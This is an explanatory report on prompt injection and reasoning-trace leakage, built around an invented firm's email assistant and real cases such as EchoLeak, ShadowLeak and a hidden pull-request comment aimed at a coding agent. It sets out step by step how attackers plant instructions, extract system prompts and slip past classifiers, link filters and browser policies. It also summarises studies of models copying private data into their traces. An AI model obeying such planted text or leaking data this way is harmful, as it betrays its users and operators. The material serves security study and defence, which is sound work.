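# Prompt injection and chain-of-thought leakage in deployed AI systems, and how well automated controls reduce them

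## How a deployed AI system handles instructions, data and reasoning

In a prompt injection attack on software built around a large language model, someone places text in the model's input that makes the model follow their instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Chain-of-thought leakage happens when the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, or private data in that text, reaches someone who should not see it. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of such software should consider.

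A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Usually one company, the provider, trains the model and serves it over the internet; examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Another company, the deployer, builds the model into a product for its staff or customers. If the deployer also lets the model use tools, such as search or email, over several steps, the product is called an agent.

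### One request through a company assistant

Calder Pumps, an invented manufacturer, gives its office staff an assistant that can read each employee's own email, search the company's internal documents and send messages. Ruth, who works in accounts, asks it to check whether the supplier Norvik has sent its February invoice and, if so, to tell Norvik when Calder will pay.

Calder's software places the operator's instructions before Ruth's question and sends both to the model. These instructions, usually called the system prompt, are a standing text written by Calder's developers. In it, the developers tell the model to help with company business and to keep bank details and salaries inside the firm. They also list the three tools and describe each one.

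The model first writes a reasoning trace, a few lines of working which state that it needs the invoice and then the payment terms. It then writes a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the search terms. The model can't access the mailbox directly, so Calder's software recognises the call, runs the search and adds Norvik's email to the text. The model continues from there with a second call, to the document search, which returns Calder's payment policy (30 days from receipt) and Norvik's supplier record, including a bank account number and somebody's mobile number. The model then reasons again, working out the payment date and copying out the account number while checking the record against the invoice. A third call sends Norvik a message. The model then writes its answer, which appears on Ruth's screen: the invoice arrived on 3 March, payment will go out on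 2 April, and Norvik has been told. Calder's software saves the whole exchange in a log.

Nothing went wrong. Ruth saw one sentence, but the model worked through several pages to produce it, and some of those pages were written by people who do not work for Calder.

### One sequence of tokens

A model receives text as a list of numbers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token a number. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, including its own response. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Ruth's request would fill a tiny part of that window.

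The operator's instructions, the question, the email, the supplier record and the model's own reasoning all go into this window as one continuous sequence. OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout for gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and run. Each message opens with a marker token and a header naming the role of whoever produced it, and further markers show where the content starts and ends. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to rank the five roles in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. In a worked example about the weather in San Francisco, a single string holds the developer's instructions, the question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the temperature the tool returned, and the model continues from the end of that string.

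*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what role labels should achieve: the operator's instructions outrank a user's message, and the model may use a tool's output as information but never follow it as a command. However, a model learns this ranking only as a tendency during training. David C contrasts this with databases, where attackers once smuggled commands into the fields of web forms. Developers stopped this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database engine cannot run the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

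Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares language models to the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tones could operate the switches. The phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Nobody has an equivalent for language models, and one reason is the flexibility people want from them. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Security*, point out that the database remedy works only where developers can separate commands from data in advance and list the permitted queries, and a model confined in that way would lose that flexibility. Ruth's assistant, for example, is useful because it can read an email that asks for a payment date and act on it.

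### The reasoning trace and where it ends up

Models write reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, because doing so improves their answers. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a model that answers in one pass has no room for scratch work or for changing its approach halfway. With a trace, it can restate the problem, try a method, check the result and drop what fails. The trace can be far longer than the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and when OpenAI asked one of its models for a joke, 128 of the 148 tokens it produced were reasoning.

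OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) shows why a model's reasoning trace has to be kept after the model writes it. The model stops each time it calls a tool, and the deployer's software sends the result back in a new request. Without its earlier reasoning, the model has only its own tool call to work from when it resumes the task. OpenAI found that returning the reasoning improved results by about 3 percent on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bugs. Someone therefore has to store the trace between requests, and it may end up in any of four places.

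Anthropic never returns a model's raw reasoning trace. It returns a summary written by a second model or, by default on its recent models, no readable text. OpenAI also offers summaries for the models it hosts. A deployer that runs a downloaded model gets the raw trace and could display it to users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises against this because the trace may contain harmful material or reveal the operator's instructions. OpenAI did not train the gpt-oss models' reasoning to the same safety standard as their answers.

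David C recommends that deployers log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. This is sound advice for catching attacks, but it also creates a second copy of whatever the model handled. Calder's log now holds Norvik's account number, which appears in the search result and, if Calder runs a downloaded model, in the trace too.

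By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, on its servers for up to 30 days. Its main API also stores responses, including the reasoning, for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. For customers who qualify for "zero data retention", OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request.

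If the provider stores nothing, the customer's software has to keep the model's reasoning trace between requests. The provider can encrypt the trace so that the customer cannot read it. OpenAI can send an encrypted trace with its response. The customer's software returns it with the next request, and OpenAI decrypts it in memory, uses it and discards it. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each thinking block, including blocks whose readable part is empty.

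Anthropic's recent models also keep the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation in the context window by default, so an account number from Ruth's first question could still be there when she asks her fifth.

### Where outside text enters and information leaves

The table follows Ruth's request in order.

| Step | Who wrote the text | Way in for outside text | Way out for information |
|---|---|---|---|
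| Operator's instructions | Calder's developers | Only if someone tampers with them | The model may repeat them |
| Question | Ruth | Yes, if she pastes in something she received | To the provider |
| Email search | Anyone who writes to Ruth | Yes | To the provider, with the next request |
| Document search | Calder's staff, and outsiders whose files Calder has stored | Yes | To the provider, with the next request |
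| Reasoning trace | The model | Indirectly, by copying | Through any of the four places above |
| Message to Norvik | The model | No | To any address the tool accepts |
| Answer | The model | No | To Ruth, and whoever she forwards it to |
| Log | Calder's software | No | To everyone with access to the log |

The email search exposes the model to the most potential attackers, because anyone who knows Ruth's address can put text in front of it without breaking into anything. An attack that arrives in material the system later reads is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. The message tool is the most obvious way for data to leave, and David C's rule for judging such tools is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had them directly. Tools that another company runs are another way for data to leave, and that company's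 own retention policy covers whatever reaches them.

### Injection, jailbreaking and the two meanings of leakage

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its own rules, for example by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as fiction. Zhu and colleagues define injection as getting the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the application developer's. If a stranger's email made Ruth's assistant forward her contracts, that would be an injection. The assistant need not have broken any rule about harmful content, since forwarding contracts is ordinary office work. Unlike a jailbreak, an indirect injection works against the user, who may only have asked a question.

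The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections is less clear when the attacker is the user. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a source with more authority, such as the operator's instructions.

"Chain-of-thought leakage" covers two largely separate problems involving a model's reasoning trace. The first is that private data can escape through the trace. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that models working as personal assistants often copied sensitive user data into their reasoning, even when instructed not to, and that the data could then slip into the answer or be extracted by a prompt injection. This harms people like Norvik's contact, whose mobile number is in the supplier record. The second problem is that outsiders can steal a provider's hidden reasoning. Providers conceal traces partly because a competitor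 could train its own model on them, and *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) recovered such traces from the models of three large providers. The two problems can overlap, since a stolen trace may contain somebody's password, but different parties control most of the defences. A deployer decides what its assistant may read and what its logs keep, while only the provider can change how it encrypts traces.

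### How researchers measure attacks and controls

A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack or a leak. Many controls are guardrails, which are automated filters that inspect the text going into or out of a model and can block or alter it. Two rates describe how well they work.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so it depends on how that goal is defined. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on an agent that had to summarise a web page and could also access a file of secrets. They counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. Ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time, except against one model, where the figure was 26 percent. A different style of attack succeeded against the same models 56 to 70 percent of the time. A low success rate therefore shows only that a particular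 system resisted a particular attack.

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still pose a high risk if the attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1 percent per attempt, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a hundred copies of one failed email will probably all fail, but emails cost little to send and the attacker can vary the wording.

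The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a control wrongly flags. Suppose Calder's assistant reads 10,000 harmless emails and five malicious ones a day, and a filter with a false positive rate of 1 percent catches all five. It will also flag 100 harmless emails, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is real. Staff who have to check every alarm may well stop checking, or ask for a looser filter.

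An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces. Published results from tests that use a fixed list of known attacks mostly show how well a system handles the attacks on that list. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests.

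Continuous security means testing, monitoring and repairing a system throughout its working life. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues recommended constant monitoring for odd behaviour because effective defences were lacking. David C adds that monitoring is useful because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, and the early ones may show up in the log as failed tool calls.

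## How prompt injection works

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate some text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore that request and write something else, and the model followed it. Goodside posted the results on Twitter, and within days Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote about them and called the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection attacks on databases. A Twitter user had already used the phrase in May, and that same month Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection".

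People soon tried the trick on live products, including an automated Twitter account that replied to posts about remote work. Users got it to recite its instructions, which told it to be positive about remote work. In November 2022, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which sorted these attacks by aim. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model do a different task, and in prompt leaking, the attacker makes it reveal its hidden instructions.

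In all of these cases the attacker typed the text into the system. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can instead hide instructions on a web page. When Microsoft's Bing Chat read their page, it followed the hidden instructions and tried to get personal details out of the user.

### Direct injection and the operator's hidden instructions

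Attackers usually use direct injection to extract the system prompt. In February 2023, a Stanford student told Bing Chat to disregard its earlier instructions and obtained its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney.

Companies often treat the instructions in a system prompt as confidential. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can contain an application's logic, its safety policies and its rules for using tools. A competitor could copy these, and an attacker could use them to plan the next step of an attack. At Calder Pumps, a dishonest employee who extracted the assistant's system prompt would know what the assistant can do and which rule to work around.

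A blunt request for the system prompt is easy to spot. An attacker can instead spread the request over a conversation, first asking about the assistant's guidelines and later asking for more precise wording, so that no single message looks suspicious. Attacks can also be automated. PLeak, one of the attacks that Nayan and colleagues tested, searches for effective questions on substitute models and then tries them on the real target. Another, LeakAgent, trains a model by trial and error to extract the prompt. The attacker doesn't need the exact text. Nayan and colleagues count a paraphrase with the same meaning as a leak, and a paraphrase would get past a filter that looks for the prompt's own words.

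Attackers might extract other secrets too by asking many questions. In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) simulated a company assistant and an attacker who had no right to see a particular document. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so finding one value among *N* equally likely ones can take log₂ *N* answers, rounded up. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so finding it can take 14 answers. Balashov and colleagues report a success rate above 99 percent for a secret of *n* bits with about *n* questions. In another run, their attacker rebuilt a 500-word report with 90 percent accuracy in 20 turns.

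This is weak evidence about real products because the simulation gave the model access to the forbidden document. An assistant that searches only the files its user may open would never load that document.

### Indirect injection, stage by stage

Suppose a stranger wants the bank details of Calder's suppliers and knows Ruth's email address.

An attacker first plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email asking the reader to collect certain details and send them to a given address. The instructions can be hidden from people in white letters on a white background. The model can often still read them, because the software that passes emails to it drops the colours and keeps the words. The model may process the email even if the recipient never opens it.

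Nothing happens until the assistant retrieves the stranger's email, and the stranger can't choose when that will be. Many assistants search by meaning. Software converts each stored passage into a list of numbers and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An email about invoices therefore comes up only when Ruth asks about something similar. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes two ways to make retrieval more likely. An attacker can send many emails, or one long email covering many office topics, which the software splits into separate passages. Weeks may pass between the email's arrival and the theft, which makes the source harder to trace.

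After retrieval, the stranger's paragraph is in the same sequence of tokens as Ruth's question, and the model has to judge from context whether to act on it. The paragraph is a polite business request, much like the supplier questions about payment dates that Ruth wants the assistant to handle. It is an attack because of who sent it and what it asks for, and the model may misjudge both.

If the model takes the paragraph as an instruction, it starts making tool calls with Ruth's access. This stage has changed the most since 2022. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, said at a security conference that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

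Finally, the data has to reach the attacker. Ruth's assistant has a message tool, but an assistant without one can leak data through its answers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and write what it found into a link, in characters that the user couldn't see. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, and Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

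ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, required no click from the user. Researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account that the tool could read. The tool then put data from the inbox into a web address and visited that address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the visit came from the provider's systems, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might show no trace of it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated tests under controlled conditions.

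Willison calls the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": the agent can see private data, it reads text from outsiders, and it can communicate with the outside world. Fogel finds this a helpful rule of thumb but warns that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the three. An attacker who only wants to change an answer needs even fewer. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. That attack succeeds if the model treats the line as an instruction, and no data has to leave the system.

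### Other places to plant text

Besides email, an attacker can use almost any other text that a system reads.

In December 2024 The Guardian reported that invisible text on a web page could make ChatGPT's search tool assess a product favourably despite bad reviews on the same page. Prompt injection can do more harm when an agent can run software. Microsoft (2026) described how a single web page, when read by an agent, could start programs on the computer running that agent.

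People can plant instructions in shared documents in the same way, and not all who do so are criminals. Nikkei Asia reported in 2025 that some academics had hidden instructions in their papers for AI reviewers to give positive reviews.

Code repositories attract attackers because strangers can often add text to them. Anyone can report a problem in a public GitHub project, and some projects have a bot that reads each report and acts on it. In June 2026, Microsoft described a report in which someone had hidden a comment aimed at such a bot, which had broad permissions. The target was a copy of a major documentation project. Microsoft believes the person was testing attacks on the copy before using or disclosing them.

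Injected instructions can also be placed in a tool's description, which is less obvious. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software, and each tool comes with text that tells the model what the tool does. Microsoft's incident responders call MCP tools the fastest-growing part of the supply chain for agents. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* warns that someone can alter the text that guides the model without changing the name and summary that people see. At Calder, the tool descriptions are among the operator's instructions, so an altered one would reach the model with the operator's authority, regardless of what Ruth asked.

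An injection can also outlast the conversation it arrives in, because some assistants save notes about a user for future conversations. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could alter the long-term memory of Google's Gemini. Gemini acted on the instructions only after the user sent another message. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed the user's involvement and Gemini notifies users when its memory changes.

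### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025. Copilot could search a user's email, files and Teams chats, and one email from an outsider could make it send data from any of them to the outsider's server. The user had to ask Copilot about a subject that brought the email up, but didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and Ravia's account explains how the researchers got past each one.

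The outermost boundary was the company itself. Only employees can use Copilot, so an outsider can't type instructions into it. But Copilot also reads employees' email, much of which is written by outsiders.

The next safeguard was a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions and keep them away from the model. The researchers worded their email as if it were meant for the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifier let it through. Better training might have helped, although Ravia says good collections of real injections are scarce. Training can also only do so much here, because an email asking an employee to gather information is normal office mail.

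The model then followed the email's instruction to pick out the most sensitive information it could see and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot couldn't send email, so the information had to get out through the answer on the user's screen. Microsoft had foreseen this and added a filter to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. The filter caught links written the usual way in Markdown, the plain-text notation Copilot uses for formatting, but missed an alternative form that works just as well.

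At this point the attack still needed the user to click a link. The researchers replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically. Copilot's web page has a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images, and it blocked the attack at first because the attacker's server wasn't on the list. But Microsoft's own services were, and one Teams service would fetch any outside address on request to show link previews. The browser requested the image through Teams, which passed the stolen data on to the attacker.

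Copilot normally names its sources, and seeing the email cited might have made the user suspicious. But the email contained an instruction to its reader not to mention it, with compliance given as the reason, and Copilot did not cite it.

The classifier checked the email's wording, the link filter how links were written, and the browser's policy domain names. None of them checked whether a stranger's email should be allowed to influence what the model did with internal files. Ravia calls this failure a "scope violation," in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to data that the text's author has no right to see.

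Microsoft took nearly five months to fix the flaw. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, the company first tried to block the attack's routes in each affected app, but there were too many routes and the model was too unpredictable. It had a patch by April but held it back when engineers found more flaws in May. The Decoder instead reports that a first fix went out in April and new problems appeared afterwards. Either way, Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts,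 though Copilot then misses anything useful in them.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Nobody is known to have used it against a real victim, according to a Microsoft statement reported in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft was well placed to check, because in the final version of the attack the data would have passed through its own Teams service. The entry at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first weaponised use of prompt injection to take data from a production system, which is a fair description if it is understood that researchers carried out the attack.

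Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* records a later flaw in Copilot that also let an unauthorised attacker obtain information by injecting commands. Microsoft had fixed this flaw too by the time it published the record.

### A coding agent in Azure DevOps

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where companies store their code and discuss changes to it. A programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which contains the change and a description, and a colleague reviews it. Some reviewers now have a coding agent read the request for them.

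On 21 July 2026, Manifold Security published *Invisible Ink*, which describes an attack on this arrangement. The attack used a pull request with a small code change and a tidy description. The description contained a comment that the reviewer's browser doesn't display but the agent receives in full. The comment contained instructions to fetch data from other projects and hide this from the reviewer. The agent could reach those projects because it worked with the reviewer's permissions, a weakness that *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) emphasises. A reviewer may have access to many projects when the person who opened the pull request has access to only one.

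Microsoft already had a control for this, which marks outside text as data so that the model is less likely to obey it. But Microsoft had applied the marking inconsistently and had not marked the pull request.

The attacker in EchoLeak needed only an email address, but attacking a private project this way requires the ability to open a pull request there, which a contractor or someone using a stolen account might have. The attack then gives that person much more access than they started with.

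### A new flaw or an old one

In both prompt injection and SQL injection, somebody supplies data that a system carries out as an instruction. David C wrote the National Cyber Security Centre's post partly because experienced developers kept treating prompt injection as another form of SQL injection. David C calls the comparison dangerous because databases can prevent these attacks completely by separating commands from data, and language models cannot.

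Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data, but each only makes an attack less likely to work. Blocking known phrases is the least effective method, because attackers can keep rewording them. David C concludes that there may never be a full fix.

People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few were protected. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Companies are now building language models into most of their software, and David C warns of a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection from the start.

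Others see prompt injection as a new form of an old problem. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. A user told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from one party and used it on behalf of another.

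PolicyLayer's *Confused Deputy* applies the idea to agents. If an MCP server uses one powerful set of credentials for every user, one user's agent can read another user's data without any injection. Ravia similarly compares Copilot in EchoLeak to a type of Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. If this view is right, the wording of an attack hardly matters. A deployer should check how much authority the agent has and make sure that each request carries only the authority of the person who made it. For example, the system would have refused to open the output file if the compiler had used the user's permissions.

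David C accepts the comparison but doubts that the same remedy will work, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". One reason to agree is that it is hard to tell whose request a model is carrying out. Hardy's compiler could have kept track of which user supplied the file name. Ruth's assistant sends a message based on her question, the operator's instructions and several retrieved texts together, and nothing in the model reliably records which of them led to the message. The same problem arises in EchoLeak. Copilot read only what its user was allowed to read, so a check on the user's permissions would have approved every file it opened, even though the relevant permissions were those of the person who sent the email.

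Willison and Baibhav Bista have proposed getting around this by dropping a model's privileges to the level of any party whose text it processes. David C finds the rule attractively simple. Under this rule, Ruth's assistant could no longer open Calder's supplier record or payment policy after reading Norvik's email. That would stop a thief who wrote in Norvik's name, but it would also keep Ruth from finding out when Calder will pay.

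Both views favour limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model, but they differ over how much safety to expect. David C advises deployers to treat filters as a way of lowering the odds of a successful attack, to beware of any product that claims to "stop" injection, and to keep language models out of jobs where the remaining risk is too high. Someone who sees injection as a permissions problem can hope for a system that stays safe even when an attacker has completely deceived the model.

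EchoLeak offers some support for that hope. Reddy and Gujral compared possible defences against each step of the attack and expected that strict limits on the browser's outgoing requests would stop the theft, but that labelling outside text would not. They did not test this experimentally. Microsoft's content security policy already limited requests in this way, and it failed because of a single service on its approved list. Fogel describes attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because it already included every command the agent needed. In other attacks, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

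## How private data leaks through reasoning traces

The assistant copied Norvik's account number into its reasoning trace during an ordinary request, without any attack. Leaks of this kind begin with this copying. The copied data can then leak if the deployer displays or logs the trace, if the model writes part of its reasoning into the answer, or if an injected instruction makes the model repeat its reasoning.

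### Copying data into the trace

In 2025, Green and colleagues measured the copying using profiles of invented people. Each prompt gave a model one person's profile, with 26 facts such as age, address and medication, and a task such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment. It then asked for one of the facts, and the model had to decide whether the task justified sharing it. A doctor needs a patient's age, for example, but a restaurant usually doesn't. With 20 profiles and eight tasks, there were 4,160 questions. The researchers instructed the model to keep real values out of its reasoning and write placeholders instead, such as the word "name" in brackets.

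The eight reasoning models in the test rarely followed that instruction. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used placeholders in 5 percent of its traces, and the other seven used them in about 1 percent or fewer. Real data appeared in 19 percent of the traces from a research model called s1, 78 percent of those from its successor, s1.1, and about half of those from each of the other six models. Size made little difference, as two models from the same family, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), had rates of 52 and 53 percent.

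To find out why, the researchers read 100 traces and 100 answers that contained leaks. In three quarters of the traces, the model had restated the private fact. For example, when asked for a user's age, it wrote that the user was 34 before considering whether to reveal it. The leaks in answers had more varied causes. The most common, at 40 percent, was that the model misjudged what the task required. In 11 percent of cases, it shared a fact because someone asked for it and it assumed the request was in good faith. Better judgement about what to share could therefore reduce leaks in answers without reducing them in traces.

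Instructions work poorly in reasoning traces because developers usually train models to follow them in answers and seldom in traces. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models from the Qwen 3 and Phi 4 families a standard test of simple, checkable instructions. The models followed 58 to 92 percent of the instructions in their answers but only 34 to 42 percent in their traces.

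The gap between answers and traces was even wider in a test with passwords. The model had confidential information that it was allowed to reveal only to a user who gave the right password. It was also told to keep the password out of both its trace and its answer, and to keep the information out of its trace. On a scale where 100 means no leaks, the largest Qwen model scored 99.9 for its answers and 11.8 for its traces, so a test of its answers alone would have found almost no leaks.

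### How the copy gets out

In the simplest case, private data leaks without any mistake in the model's answer, because the trace may already be on a screen or in a log. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes among its attackers anyone who later gains access to stored traces or logs, for example through debugging or review tools. At Calder, that could be a support engineer who has no access to supplier records but can open the assistant's log. If Calder deletes Norvik's record, the copy in the log remains. Panfilov and colleagues showed that even traces a provider encrypts can reach outsiders.

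A model's reasoning can also spill into its answer. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly with a placeholder for the user's age, closed its trace and refused to give the age. It then started reasoning again in the answer and wrote that the user was 41. The researchers searched answers for phrases that typically open a trace, such as "Okay," and found spilled reasoning in 5.6 percent of answers on average. The rate was 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 percent for s1. Not every spill contains private data, but software that hides only the marked trace will miss every spill, because the spilled reasoning comes after the marker that ends the trace.

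An attacker can cause the same leak on purpose. A trace hidden from the user is still in the model's context window while the model writes its answer. Green and colleagues added an instruction to the end of the prompt that told the model to repeat its reasoning. They compared this with a similar attack on the system prompt, which held the user's profile. The attack on the reasoning revealed at least one private fact that the other attack did not in 24.7 percent of cases on average, and in 49.5 percent for s1.1.

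These figures measure the additional leakage an attacker gains by targeting the trace as well, so the total from both attacks would be higher. However, the researchers placed their instruction directly in the prompt, whereas a stranger who emails Ruth would need the assistant to retrieve the email and then obey it. Puerto and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026 on real conversations between users and chatbots. It lowered the privacy score of the larger Phi 4 model's answers by 15 to 19 points, depending on how they had trained the model.

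Private data copied into a trace can also leak in a later turn of the conversation, even after the original record is removed. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested this with records of invented people. A user asked for another person's record, and the model refused but copied some of the record into its trace. The researcher then removed the record from the system prompt, left the trace in the conversation and had the user ask what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B Think, a small open model, repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations, and the Swiss model Apertus 8B did so in 2 of 22. Other models almost never did.

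### Plain and step-by-step prompting

People can also ask a model to reason aloud, and Ahrend and colleagues measured how this affects leaks of personal data. Each prompt gave a model one invented item, such as an email address, and then asked for it. Each prompt had a plain version and a step-by-step version, which also told the model to explain its thinking. They tested 11 types of data, from job titles to credit card numbers, and ran each version 100 times per type on six models. A trial counted as a leak if the exact item appeared anywhere in the output.

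The six models leaked the private item in 52.3 percent of plain trials and 86.3 percent of step-by-step trials. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.3 rose from 56 to 99 percent. With plain prompting, it repeated an email address once in 100 trials and never repeated a credit card number. With step-by-step prompting, it repeated the email address every time and the card number 91 times. OpenAI's o3 leaked the least of the six, but its rate still rose from 17 to 64 percent. Its rate for card numbers rose only from 4 to 15 percent. In about a third of the step-by-step trials, o3 replied that it could not share its internal reasoning.

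The increase appeared in every model, but the experiment's design makes it hard to say how much of it came from reasoning. The step-by-step prompt also worded the question differently and required a different output format, with a list of steps followed by a field for the final answer. A model may supply a card number just to fill in a field. To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers would have had to use the same question and format in both prompts.

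The prompts also asked directly for data that the user, in the scenario, had just supplied, and they described the whole exchange as fictional. Returning someone's own email address on request is hardly a breach of privacy. The assistant was supposed to follow a rule against repeating personal data, but the prompt templates that Ahrend and colleagues published don't contain one. Their percentages therefore measure how readily a model repeats data on request, not how often Ruth's assistant would reveal a supplier's number to the wrong person.

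Exact matching, by contrast, can undercount leaks because it misses paraphrases and hints. This probably matters little for card numbers, because the models in this test always repeated an item in full or not at all. It matters more for facts that can be worded in many ways, such as an illness. Finally, the models in this test wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to, and the researchers switched off built-in reasoning for the plain trials where they could. Because they counted leaks in the steps and leaks in the answer together, the study can't show how often private data appears in the trace but not in the answer.

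### The effect of longer reasoning

Green and colleagues made three models reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends a trace with a phrase such as "But, wait". When they lengthened the traces from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share containing at least one private fact rose by 12 percentage points on average. Over the same range, the answers became about 10 points more private.

The models had become more cautious about sharing anything, including facts that the task required. One model's rate of sharing appropriate facts fell by 8 percentage points. Longer reasoning therefore moved private data from the answers into the traces, and a deployer who checked only the answers would have seen privacy improve.

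Ahrend and colleagues found a different pattern when they capped reasoning at five levels between 0 and 1,035 tokens. Most of the increase in leakage came as soon as they allowed any reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 leaked in 46 percent of trials without reasoning, 93 percent with up to 138 tokens and 87 percent at the highest cap. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 47 to 53 percent and then hardly changed. Only o3's rate kept rising, from 0 percent at 138 tokens to 57 percent at 1,035, which the researchers attribute to low caps cutting off its responses before it had finished.

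The two results are compatible. Ahrend and colleagues put a single item in each prompt, so once a model had repeated it, further reasoning couldn't leak anything more. Green and colleagues' profiles held 26 facts, so a longer trace had more chances to mention one of them. Real assistants are closer to the second case, since a mailbox holds far more than one secret. Shorter reasoning would probably reduce the exposure, but Qwen3's result at 138 tokens suggests that a deployer can't rely on it.

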